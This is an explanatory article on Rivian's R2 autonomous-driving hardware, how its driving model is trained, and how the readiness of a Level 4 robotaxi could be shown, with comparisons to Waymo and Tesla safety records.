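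Rivian rates each RAP1 chip at 800 trillion operations a second, so two chips together reach 1,600 trillion. Press reports often mix up the two figures. The Next Web and *Rivian LiDAR and RAP1* (Castillo, 2026) both give 1,600 trillion for a single chip, but Rajagopalan and *Rivian develops its own silicon for self-driving* (Flaherty) give 800 trillion.

The full rating is in "sparse INT8" operations, and both words make the number larger:

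- **INT8** means that the chip calculates with eight-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 different values. Neural networks tolerate this rounding fairly well, and a chip can do many more of these operations in a second than it could with more precise numbers.
- **Sparse** means that the rating includes multiplications by zero, which the chip skips. Chipmakers commonly assume that half of a network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are zero, which doubles the rating. If Rivian did the same, its two chips would manage about 800 trillion operations a second on a network without those zeros.

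The neural engine also has to wait for data from memory, which RAP1 can move at 205 gigabytes a second. At that rate, the chip would need about 10 milliseconds to read a hypothetical network of two billion one-byte weights. At 30 frames a second, a new set of images arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the chip could read the whole network only about three times per frame, however fast it calculated. Rivian put the memory in the same package as the processor to raise this limit, and it also compresses the weights.

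Operations per second do not measure how well a car drives. A faster chip can run a larger network or finish sooner, but it won't correct a network that misjudges the speed of oncoming traffic. Rivian's Gen 3 computer, for example, has four times the peak performance of its predecessor, yet Castillo reports that in May 2026 Rivian's Philbin did not expect a noticeable gap between R2s with and without lidar for some time.

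### How much data the cameras produce

Rajagopalan preferred another measure of the computer, the five billion pixels of sensor data it can process in a second. Rivian's presentation did not give the cameras' frame rate, but 30 frames a second is a reasonable assumption:

65 million pixels × 30 frames a second = 1.95 billion pixels a second

That is 39 per cent of the stated capacity. The cameras would use 78 per cent at 60 frames a second and reach the limit at about 77. The computer therefore seems to have room for more cameras or faster ones, though the stated capacity doesn't show how large a network it can run on those pixels.

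Cameras provide much more detail than lidar. By the same estimate, at 30 frames a second they would produce nearly 400 pixels for every point from a lidar that measures five million points a second. The lidar's advantage is that each point includes a measured distance.

### Three different R2s

Uber is waiting for a later version of the R2 than the one already on the road, and a third version falls between them.

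| | R2 sold since June 2026 | R2 with Gen 3 | R2 robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Improved Gen 2, without lidar | Gen 3, with lidar and two RAP1s | Gen 3 plus further equipment, mostly undisclosed |
| Users | Private owners | Rivian employees, then private owners | Uber and its fleet partners |
| Driving | Level 2 | Level 2 at first; higher levels planned | Level 4 |
| Status at the start of December 2026 | On sale | Test cars on the road; no customer deliveries | No prototype shown publicly, as far as is known |

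A Rivian spokesperson told InsideEVs that the company did not plan to retrofit early R2s with lidar. According to Castillo, Rivian warns on a support page published in October that neither a later delivery date nor a subscription to its driver-assistance software guarantees lidar or RAP1.

Rivian originally planned to put Gen 3 in the R2 in late 2026. In late September, Chip Newcom, Rivian's head of investor relations, said only employees would get it then, with customers to follow in 2027. Lambert (2026) points out in *Rivian* that the original date still technically holds, but that the change could count as a delay.

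Gen 3 cars exist. Rivian showed a prototype R2 with lidar at the December event, and in June someone spotted one that looked like a production car near its headquarters. The October support page describes test cars collecting data. As of early December, however, there were no public reports of employees receiving theirs. Rivian has scheduled a second Autonomy & AI Day for 9 December, when Castillo expects it to announce which versions will get lidar and when customers can order them.

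Even if Rivian meets the new date, it will have little time to find hardware faults that its own tests missed. If customers received the first Gen 3 cars in July 2027 and Uber's service began in July 2028, Rivian would have only a year of ordinary use to learn from. A fault that takes two hot summers to disable a lidar might not appear until the robotaxis were already carrying passengers.

The robotaxi itself is at an earlier stage of development. In March, Rivian and its suppliers apparently still had to buy the tooling to build it, according to Fortune (2026). RivianTrackr's *Rivian Point-to-Point This Year, Eyes Off Next, Says RJ Scaringe* mentions that some cars will be running before the service opens in 2028. These are presumably test cars.

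### What a car needs when nobody can take over

If the power steering fails in an ordinary R2, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so it needs a backup for steering and for every other part it needs to stop safely.

If the main steering motor fails as a robotaxi rounds a bend, the car has to detect the fault within a fraction of a second, switch to the backup motor and stay in its lane. It then has to pull over where it will not block traffic, turn on its hazard lights and alert a remote operator. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. Braking hard in the bend would be simpler, but the car behind might hit the robotaxi.

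| Need | Reason | What Rivian has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup steering | One failed motor must not leave the car uncontrolled | Nothing public |
| Backup braking | No foot can press the pedal | Nothing public |
| Backup power | One blown fuse could cut the steering, brakes and computer together | Nothing public |
| Backup computing | The car must keep driving until it has stopped | Two RAP1s with built-in fault checks, but not that one can drive alone |
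| Sensor cleaning | Mud or salt can blind a camera, and no driver will wipe it off | Nothing public |
| Safe stop | Level 4 requires it | The contract's Level 4 standard implies it; the method is not public |

Motor1's *Uber, Rivian, And The $1.25 Billion Robotaxi Deal* expects the robotaxi to have backup steering and braking, more computing power, and more cameras and radars than the consumer version. It also says Rivian has "signaled" extra sensors, but doesn't specify which. Rivian's filing describes the robotaxi only as an R2 with its Level 4 system. The press release by Rivian and Uber calls the version with two RAP1s "the consumer platform", so the robotaxi's computer may be different. Rivian designed the RAP1 so that more than two can be linked together.

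RAP1 has safety features that check for faults. In some parts of the chip, two circuits do the same calculation and compare results. Its memory corrects certain errors, and software tests the chip when the car starts and again at intervals. These features help the car detect a failed chip, but it then needs a backup to take over the driving.

The second RAP1 could in principle pull the car over if the first failed. If the five billion pixels a second divide evenly between the chips, one chip could process 2.5 billion, enough for all the cameras at 30 frames a second. The second chip would also need its own power supply and connections to the sensors, and a neural network small enough to run on one chip. That network could be much simpler than one that has to finish the trip, because it would only have to get the car to the side of the road.

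Rivian also plans to offer Level 4 to private owners. A software update cannot add backup hardware such as a second steering motor, so any R2 that is to reach Level 4 through an update must leave the factory with its backups installed. Rivian has not said whether the first consumer Gen 3 cars will have them. If they don't, those cars may never qualify as Level 4, even with the lidar and both chips.

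The convertible R2s in Uber's purchase guarantee should already have the backups, since their hardware must be capable of Level 4. The redacted item they lack may therefore be something more minor, such as cabin cameras or self-closing doors, but this is a guess.

### Compared with Waymo and Tesla

Waymo has generally used more sensors than Rivian plans to, and Tesla has used fewer. The Waymo figures in this table are for the sixth-generation system the company presented in 2024, and the Tesla figures are for the Model Y, which Tesla used to start its robotaxi service in 2025.

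| | Cameras | Radars | Lidars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Rivian, consumer Gen 3 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Tesla Model Y | 8 | None | None |

The R2's camera and radar counts are close to Waymo's, but the two differ more in lidar. Waymo's four lidars cover the whole area around the car, while the R2's single lidar covers only what is ahead. At a junction, a Waymo can use lidar, radar and cameras to measure the distance to a car coming from the side. An R2 might have only radar and cameras for this, depending on how wide its lidar's view is. Waymo also uses outside microphones, which can pick up a siren before the ambulance is in sight.

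Extra cameras and radars would make Rivian's robotaxi more like Waymo's, but it would still lack lidar at the sides and rear.

### Does a robotaxi need lidar?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that self-driving cars do not need lidar. CleanTechnica's *Rivian Has A Different Take On Autonomous Cars* (2025) lists two of his objections, that lidar costs too much and that it spoils the shape of the car. It also repeats a report that Waymo's sensors add $100,000 to the price of each vehicle.

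These objections are now much weaker, at least for a single lidar. Newcom put the cost at "a few hundred dollars", and Rivian has hidden the sensor so the R2 has no bump on its roof. If each lidar cost $500, fitting one to all 10,000 Phase 1 cars would cost $5 million, about 1 per cent of the cars' total cost at the R2's lowest retail price. Rivian even expects the whole set of Gen 3 hardware to cost less than Gen 2, according to *Rivian Says Gen 3 Autonomy Hardware Will Cost Less Than Gen 2* (Castillo, 2026).

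Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree. Philbin responds that Rivian feeds data from all the sensors into one network, which learns in training how much weight to give each, instead of writing rules for resolving conflicts. This avoids clumsy rules, but it also makes it hard to check how the network will handle conflicts that weren't in its training data.

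The case for lidar is that it can detect hazards in the rare cases when cameras miss them. Philbin said that cameras alone can handle most driving tasks most of the time, but that full autonomy also has to work on a moonless night and in snow. If cameras missed one hazard in 10,000, radar and lidar together missed one in 1,000, and these failures were unrelated, all the sensors would miss the same hazard only once in 10 million.

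In practice, the same bad weather can affect every sensor. If 1 per cent of the cameras' misses happened in conditions that also caused the radar and lidar to miss, the combined rate would be about one in 900,000. (All these rates are invented.) That is 11 times worse than the ideal figure, but still about 90 times better than cameras alone. Extra sensors also don't help when the car detects the hazard but then makes a bad decision.

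InsideEVs writes that most experts consider lidar crucial to safe autonomous driving. Castillo (2026), who owns two Rivians, disagrees in *Rivian Doesn't Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*. He thinks cameras are improving fast enough for Rivian to drop lidar altogether. The company has given his view some support, since Philbin says that R2s without lidar will be able to drive from door to door with the driver's hands off the wheel.

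But a driver will be watching the road in those cars. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the driver can brake, and the miss may never appear in crash statistics. Good results from supervised driving are therefore weak evidence that a robotaxi can do without lidar. Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates would not isolate the effect of lidar either, because the companies also differ in their software, maps and choice of roads. A fairer test would run the same driving system with and without lidar data on the same recorded trips and count the hazards each version missed.

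Rivian could run that test itself once it has enough Gen 3 cars on the road. Even if the results favoured cameras, Rivian might need Uber's agreement to remove the lidar from Uber's cars, since the two companies specify the robotaxi together under the Vehicle Production Agreement.

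## How Rivian trains its driving software

The Large Driving Model is the neural network that plans the car's path. It learns first by imitating people who drive Rivians, then by generating its own paths, which Rivian scores. One version already helps drive customers' cars under supervision, and a later one is supposed to drive the robotaxi.

### From written rules to a learned model

Scaringe explained at the December 2025 event (transcribed by Coconote) that self-driving systems generally worked in two stages until the early 2020s. One program identified the objects around the car. A second program, the planner, followed rules engineers had written, such as stopping if a pedestrian stood within two metres of a crossing.

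An engineer can read such a rule and correct it, but it has exceptions. A pedestrian at a crossing may be waiting for a friend or waving the car through. Each exception needs another rule, and the rules start to conflict.

Rivian began a new design in early 2022 and launched its first cars built around a learned model, the second-generation (Gen 2) R1s, in mid-2024. Tesla changed its approach in early 2024, when version 12 of its driver-assistance system, FSD, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single neural network, according to *Tesla FSD vs Rivian Autonomy+ Ahead of Autonomy & AI Day* (Castillo, 2026).

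A learned model is harder to repair than hand-written code because there is no line of code to fix. If it brakes too late at crossings, engineers have to change the training and then check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else.

Scaringe told Top Gear that Rivian had "basically thrown away the rule-based environment". He was referring to how the car picks a path, but Rivian still uses the rules of the road to score paths during training.

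### A path as a sentence

Rivian's model uses early fusion, which means it combines camera pixels, radar echoes and, on cars with lidar, lidar points before identifying objects. A few dark pixels and a faint radar echo might each be too weak to indicate a pedestrian, but together they can be enough.

The output is a trajectory, which specifies where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds. Other software turns it into steering, acceleration and braking.

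The model builds the trajectory much as a language model builds a sentence. A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and chooses the next. In Rivian's model each token is a short segment of the path, according to Coconote's summary of the event. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its segments:

P(path) = P(segment 1) × P(segment 2, given segment 1) × P(segment 3, given segments 1 and 2) × …

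Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist. The model gives a 60 per cent probability to a first segment that moves left and 40 per cent to one that slows down. If the car moves left, a second segment that carries on past the cyclist has a probability of 90 per cent. Those two segments together have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

Choosing between segments also keeps the model from averaging different drivers' paths. If half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicted their average path would drive into the obstacle.

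In the first stage of training, the model receives the start of a recorded clip and predicts the next segment, and training raises the probability of whatever the human driver did. Because the recording already shows what the driver did, nobody has to label the correct path by hand, just as nobody has to label the next word in a book.

MotionLM, a 2023 model by Seff and colleagues presented in Vanhoucke's slides on Waymo, also borrows from language models. Like Rivian's model, it treats trajectories as sentences made of small motions.

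Imitation has two weaknesses. Small errors can build up, because a car that drifts slightly off the human's path enters situations that are rare in the recordings, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. The model also copies people's bad habits. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on path planning, gives speeding as an example and proposes a second stage of training that rewards safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Rivian uses the same kind of second stage.

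### Scoring paths against each other

WardsAuto reports that Rivian uses a method called Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to compare driving options. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it to train a language model on mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average.

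For driving, the model generates several paths for one scene. Each path gets a score, which the method converts into an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a two-way street while another car approaches. The model generates four paths, with these invented scores:

| Path | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
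| Waits for the other car, then passes the van | 1 | +0.5 | +1.41 |
| Waits, but brakes too hard | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits long after the road is clear | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulls out in front of the other car | 0 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is √((0.5² + 0² + 0² + 0.5²) ÷ 4), or about 0.354. Dividing 0.5 by 0.354 gives 1.41.

Training then makes the segments of the first path more likely in similar scenes and those of the last path less likely. The two middle paths don't affect the update. The method also limits how much a single update can change the model, so one odd group of paths doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

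Older methods commonly train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each situation is. GRPO uses the group's average instead. According to *DS190 Improve ego vehile performance*, a student project on path planning, a critic can nearly double the memory that training needs.

The advantage only measures how a path compares with the others generated for the same scene. If the four scores were 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the best path would still get +1.41, even though all four were poor. If all four scores were equal, the model would learn nothing from the scene. GRPO therefore works only if the model already generates some good paths, and a high advantage is not evidence that a path is safe.

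How the model drives also depends on how paths are scored. Coconote's summary mentions "road-rule rankers", but Rivian's public account of the system doesn't list the rules or their weights. If the scoring penalized hard braking heavily and hesitation only lightly, the model could learn to wait at a junction until the road was completely empty.

The score also has to account for paths the human driver in the recording didn't take, so training has to estimate what would have happened on them. If the approaching car repeats its recorded movements, it will hit a Rivian that pulls out, even where a real driver would have had time to brake. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes Nvidia software that combines GRPO with simulated road users who react to the car. In its account, Rivian doesn't say whether its own training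 works this way.

### Fitting the model into the car

Rivian trains a large model in data centres and then distils it by training a smaller model to reproduce its output. The smaller model has to run on the car's computer, which has limited memory and only a fraction of a second for each decision.

The small model can learn more from the large model's output than from the recording alone. In the scene with the van, the recording shows only that the driver waited. The large model might assign a probability of 70 per cent to waiting, 25 per cent to creeping forward for a better view and 5 per cent to pulling out. The small model also learns from these probabilities that creeping forward is a reasonable second choice.

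But a smaller model can't store everything, and its handling of rare scenes is the easiest to lose because those scenes barely affect the average error. If one training scene in 100,000 contains a ladder lying in the road, the small model could match the large one in 99.999 per cent of scenes and still drive into the ladder. Rivian therefore has to test the small model that goes into the car, however well the large one performs. It may also need different versions for its Gen 2 and Gen 3 computers.

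The car's driving model changes only when Rivian sends a software update, so a driver may have to correct the same mistake every morning for months.

### The data loop

Customers' cars supply the clips. The car's Autonomy Data Recorder has a list of triggers for saving an event. A sudden swerve could plausibly be one, such as when the owner of an R2 that is driving hands-free steers around a mattress. The car tags the clip and uploads it to Rivian's cloud, where it is labelled automatically. Rivian then trains the large model on the clip, distils that model into a new small one and sends the small model to the fleet. Scaringe calls this cycle a "data flywheel", because better software should attract more users, who then supply more data.

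Automatic labelling software can use later images to label earlier ones. If a shape 80 metres ahead is unclear but can be recognised as a mattress two seconds later, the software can label it as a mattress in the earlier images too.

Philbin told TechCrunch that the fleet uploads more than 400,000 sequences a day (Lambert, 2026, *Rivian buys startup to turn 400,000 daily clips into 3D sims*). The sequences come from R1s, R2s and delivery vans whose owners have agreed to share camera data, and Rivian aggregates and anonymises them, according to Castillo (2026, *Rivian Acquires Third Dimension to Build AI Driving Simulations*).

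The number of clips is less impressive than it looks. *Rivian buys Third Dimension AI to simulate real-world driving scenes* (Dina, 2026) puts the number of participating vehicles in the "tens of thousands". If 50,000 took part, each would send eight clips a day. Lambert adds that few of the clips show edge cases, the rare situations that are hardest for a driverless car. A thousand more clips of one car following another on a dry motorway would barely improve the model.

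Lidar should make some of the data more useful. If the cameras put a parked car at 40 metres and the lidar measures 46, training can use the lidar measurement to correct the camera estimate. Rivian calls its future lidar R2s a "ground truth fleet" for this reason, and the correction could also help cars that have only cameras and radar. But customers won't receive those R2s until 2027, as Lambert reported in September.

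### Third Dimension and simulation

On 22 October 2026, Rivian announced that it had bought Third Dimension AI, a startup with 15 employees, most of them in Britain. Rivian didn't disclose the price. Tolga Kart and Piotr Sokólski founded the startup in 2024. Kart had worked on simulation for Tesla's Autopilot, and Sokólski had done similar work at Wayve. Third Dimension's early product built 3D worlds for video games and other uses.

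The software turns camera footage of a real street into a 3D scene that engineers can edit. They can move the cameras and other road users, and change the light or the weather. For example, engineers could turn one clip of a child running after a ball into 240 tests by combining five starting positions for the child, four speeds for the car, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather.

Earlier simulators mostly relied on video game engines, and Kart told TechCrunch that their worlds still look different from real roads. A network trained in them might, for example, learn to recognise pedestrians by their overly smooth simulated surfaces and then do worse with a real one in a crumpled coat. Scenes that start from real footage should reduce this problem.

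Simulation lets Rivian run every new version of its software through the same 10,000 difficult scenes and check, for example, whether an update that improved left turns has made the car worse around cyclists. Rivian can also let the simulated car crash to see what happens when nobody takes over, which costs less than crashing a real one.

It is less reliable in three other respects:

- **Hidden areas:** The cameras never recorded what was behind the parked van, so the software has to invent it. Moving the car far from its original path exposes more of these invented areas.
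- **Sensors:** Changing the picture to rain is easier than reproducing how spray affects a radar echo or a lidar beam. A clip from a car without lidar contains no real lidar data at all.
- **People:** A simulated driver might brake politely where a real one would accelerate.

Simulation also can't establish how often a situation occurs. Suppose the car fails in 1 per cent of simulated runs with a child and a ball. If such a scene comes up once in a million miles, the car would fail about once in 100 million miles. If it comes up once in 10,000 miles, the car would fail about once in a million miles. Rivian needs records from real roads to choose between those figures. The calculation also leaves out situations that nobody has recorded or thought of.

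### What owners can use today

The main feature is Universal Hands-Free, which Rivian released for Gen 2 R1s in December 2025. At launch, it worked on more than 3.5 million miles of road in the United States and Canada, up from less than 150,000. It is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and changes lanes when the driver uses the turn signal, but it doesn't follow a route.

Universal Hands-Free is part of Autonomy+, which costs $49.99 a month or a one-time $2,500. Rivian began charging for it in April 2026 after a free trial, according to *Rivian limits point-to-point driving to invite-only testers under NDA* (Lambert, 2026).

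The next feature, Point to Point, should follow the navigation route through turns, junctions and motorway interchanges. It uses the Large Driving Model and is also Level 2, as Potter explains in *Rivian Begins Invite-Only Rollout Of Its New Self-Driving Tech*. In December 2025 Scaringe promised that it would begin to reach customers in 2026. By 3 December 2026 Rivian had invited its first testers, but there was no public confirmation that any had received it. Rivian planned to release it to them that month and to other subscribers in 2027.

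Even if the testers get point-to-point driving by New Year, Rivian will have only narrowly kept its promise. The first testers are selected owners in California and Florida, where the robotaxi service is also due to start. Stumpf reports in *Rivian Is Inviting Owners To Beta Test Its New Point-To-Point Assisted Driving* that Rivian selects them partly by their safety scores and how often they use its existing features. At first the car won't drive itself out of a parking space or park itself at the destination. Tesla's FSD, which Castillo considers the best Level 2 system on sale, does both.

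Outsiders may learn little from these tests. Testers are not allowed to film, post about or describe the features, even in a group chat, but they can report safety problems to the federal road safety regulator, according to *Rivian Autonomy Early Access Invites Go Out, Terms Detailed* (Castillo, 2026). Rivian will collect testers' locations and footage from inside and outside the car, and can keep the data for up to five years after they leave the program.

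In December 2025, before these restrictions, the TechCrunch reporter Sean O'Kane took a 15-minute demonstration ride in an R1S running the Large Driving Model. He wrote in *Riding onboard with Rivian's race to autonomy* (2025) that the ride reminded him how hard autonomous driving is. At an average of 20 mph, a ride of that length covers five miles. It can expose clumsy driving at ordinary junctions, but even a flawless ride would not show whether the software has failures that occur once in 100,000 miles.

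### Whether customers' miles lead to a driverless car

Scaringe's case for the robotaxi relies heavily on data from customers' cars. In March he named the "growing data flywheel" first among his reasons to expect rapid progress, The Next Web reported. More cars encounter more unusual events, and Rivian's customers buy the cars and drive them, while a company that relied on its own test fleet would have to pay for both the cars and the drivers.

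He also argues that what the software learns carries over to better hardware, just as a driver with poor eyesight who gets glasses sees better and doesn't forget how to drive. The comparison is a little generous, because a person can use new glasses at once, but a network has to learn to interpret lidar points. Rivian has few cars with lidar to supply the training data for that.

A more serious objection is that supervised driving hides the failures that matter most. Suppose customers drive a million miles with the system on and take over once every 50 miles, or 20,000 times. Most of them are impatient or want another lane, but five of the takeovers prevent a crash. Rivian then has 20,000 recordings of takeovers and no crashes, and has to work out which five were serious. (These figures are invented too.)

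Some failures leave no recording. If the cameras miss a pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement in time, neither the car nor the driver brakes, and probably nothing triggers an upload. Even when a driver takes over, the clip shows how the human solved the problem, but not whether the car would have recovered or reached a safe stop by itself, as Level 4 requires.

Philbin has partly answered this objection, though not explicitly. He says simulation lets Rivian recreate difficult conditions without waiting for them to happen on the road. Rivian could replay all 20,000 takeovers in simulation without the human and count how many end in a crash. Lidar could also help with the silent failures if the car uploaded a clip whenever the lidar detected an object that the cameras missed. Neither technique would find a failure that affects every sensor and leaves no trace in the clips.

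The experience of other companies suggests that customers' data is useful but neither necessary nor enough. Waymo runs driverless taxis without selling cars to the public. Tesla has a far larger customer fleet than Rivian, yet its owners still have to watch the road almost three years after version 12, and Tesla expects to let their cars drive unsupervised in its robotaxi network only around the second quarter of 2027. (Tesla did open a robotaxi service of its own in 2025, at first with an employee in each car.)

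Rivian's schedule is tighter. It plans to begin the first customer tests of Point to Point in December 2026 and to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in 2028, one to two years later. Rivian has lidar and radar, which Tesla's cars lack, and it can copy methods that others have worked out. But it will have little time to collect lidar data from customers before the service is due to open, and much of that data will come from uneventful driving.

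## How driverless readiness could be shown

Some of Uber's payments to Rivian depend on "proven autonomy quality", but neither company has published what would count as proof. Developers and regulators use four kinds of evidence to judge whether a Level 4 system is ready, and each can make a car look more ready than it is.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per mile | How often a human supervisor steps in | Varies with the route and the supervisor's nerves; doesn't show whether the car would have coped alone |
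| Crashes per mile | Harm on real roads | The worst crashes are so rare that a small fleet may have none for years |
| Simulated or staged scenarios | How the car handles dangerous situations | Covers only the situations that engineers thought to include |
| Safety case | Whether the developer has an argument and evidence for each known hazard | The developer writes it, and may miss a hazard |

### Why rare takeovers are not enough

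Companies that test self-driving cars in California file annual reports on when their human drivers had to take control. A falling rate of takeovers is a sign of progress if the roads and the drivers stay the same. But a company could lower its rate by moving its tests from central San Francisco to a quiet suburb.

Suppose an R2 needs help once every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would take over about once a year, and might reasonably conclude that the car can drive itself. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would run into the same kind of trouble 137 times a day with nobody at the wheel. If one in ten of these cases ended in an injury, the fleet would have 10 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in its cities at 3.77. (The takeover figures are invented.)

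The outcome depends on whether the car can stop safely by itself, which a takeover leaves untested.

Supervisors also become less reliable as the car improves. Uber (2025) warns in its safety guidelines for robotaxi companies that supervisors find it harder to stay focused when they rarely have to intervene. A low takeover rate can therefore partly reflect moments when the supervisor should have stepped in but wasn't paying attention.

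### How many miles it would take

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). To be 95 per cent confident that a car beats the human rate, its developer needs enough miles for a car that was only as safe as people to have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through them without a death:

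e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 250 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 50 years to cover it. A fleet of 10,000 would need six months, but that is every car in Phase 1, so Uber and its fleet partners would have to deploy them all before they could tell whether the cars were safe enough.

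A single death would raise the requirement from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing the first 250 million miles without a death, so failing this test would not show that a car was dangerous.

Companies therefore look at less severe crashes, which happen far more often. The human drivers' crash rates in the first three rows below come from Waymo's analysis of the cities where it operates.

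| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none | Time for 100 cars | Time for 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2 months | 14 hours |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 4½ months | 33 hours |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 years | 10 days |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 50 years | 6 months |

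(The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last one counts deaths nationwide and the others count vehicles involved in crashes.)

This shortcut assumes that a car that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones. That is plausible, since avoiding either takes much the same skills, but a car could almost never hit anything and still, once in 50 million miles, misread a red light at full speed and kill someone. That fault would add only 0.02 injury crashes per million miles but cause 2 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

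The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Miles driven before a large software update partly reflect a different driving system. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few, and it evaluates every new version separately before release.

### Simulated crashes and safety cases

Simulation can provide some of the evidence on deaths that road miles cannot. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the study included only crashes that people had got into, so it could not reveal a fatal mistake that only a computer would make.

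Uber's guidelines recommend combining simulation with tests on a closed track and on public roads. They also call for developers to show that their simulators are realistic. If a simulator gives the car perfect grip, software that passes a braking test there might still let a real car slide on San Francisco's wet cable-car tracks. Even with a good simulator, a developer can keep adjusting the software until it passes every test, so a high score is stronger evidence if the engineers who trained the system had never seen the scenarios.

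A safety case brings all this evidence together in one argument. It starts with a claim, for example that the robotaxi is acceptably safe on certain streets at up to 45 mph. The developer then lists what could go wrong and gives evidence that the car can handle each problem. For a steering failure, the evidence might be 500 track runs in which engineers switched off the main steering motor at different speeds. The developer must also state the argument's assumptions, such as that the backup motor has its own power supply. If a reviewer found that both motors shared a fuse, that assumption would be false, and the safety case would be flawed even if the car had handled all 500 runs well.

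Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, to decide whether to release its software, then checks that judgement against its crash record. A safety case can be checked in ways that a mileage figure can't. However, the developer chooses what to include, and a hazard that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the argument and the tests.

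### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison counts every crash, regardless of fault. The counts below follow from the crash reductions Waymo published.

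| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Earlier results were similar. A peer-reviewed study from 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In the same study, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92 per cent and injury crashes at junctions by 96 per cent, Waymo reported. Waymo's later updates showed 92 per cent fewer serious crashes through December 2025 and 94 per cent fewer through March 2026. Each total includes the earlier miles, so the results are not independent confirmations.

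In judging Waymo's safety record, the number of miles driven matters more than their share of all American driving. The Verge reported an objection from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, and that fraction is still below 0.01 per cent. But if Waymo's cars crashed as often as people do, 58 serious crashes would have been expected, and the chance of having only 3 would be practically zero.

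The objection is stronger for deaths. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test fatal crashes separately. Its total has passed 250 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. The threshold is also based on a national death rate that may not suit city streets.

The human average is also a fairly low bar, since it includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo with a stricter benchmark, human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

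Waymo runs the main analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the work. The comparison leaves out motorways and Miami, one of the two cities where Uber and Rivian plan to start. None of the five areas it covers gets much snow.

The safety benefit varies by place and type of crash. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90 per cent below the human rate in San Francisco but only 65 per cent below in Los Angeles. Its rate of rear-end crashes was only 48 per cent below the human rate. The figures don't include information on fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

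A good crash record does not rule out serious faults, either. In late November 2026, InsideEVs carried reports that Waymo was recalling its robotaxis because they responded poorly to human instructions. Waymo had also taken its cars off all American highways after a ban in California. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have given much warning of a highway problem.

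Waymo's results are evidence that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver in San Francisco, but they are only weak evidence about the R2's safety because it will have different software and sensors.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is harder to interpret, because many of its robotaxi rides have had an employee on board. In spring 2026, all its paid rides in California still had a safety monitor in the car, according to InsideEVs, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Tesla had not applied to test there without a driver. A few Tesla cars were running unsupervised in Austin, where the rules are looser. By late November, its driverless Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, was available in Dallas.

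Miles driven with a monitor cannot be added to driverless miles, because the monitor may have prevented crashes. A fair comparison with Waymo would need separate figures for Tesla's unsupervised miles and crashes. Tesla had only a few unsupervised cars in the spring, so they cannot have driven many miles.

### How long other companies took

| Company | Starting point | Driverless rides for the public | Time |
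|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009, as a Google project | 2020, in Phoenix | 11 years |
| Tesla | 2020, when customers began testing supervised driving on city streets | A few cars in Austin by spring 2026 | More than 5 years |
| Nuro, with Lucid and Uber | Late 2025, with safety drivers | Planned for early 2027 | About 15 months |
| Rivian | 2022, when it began its present software design | Planned for 2028 | 6 to 7 years |

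Nuro's 15 months are the exception, but they cover only its work on the Lucid. Nuro had held a California permit for driverless testing since 2020, so it brought years of experience to the new car.

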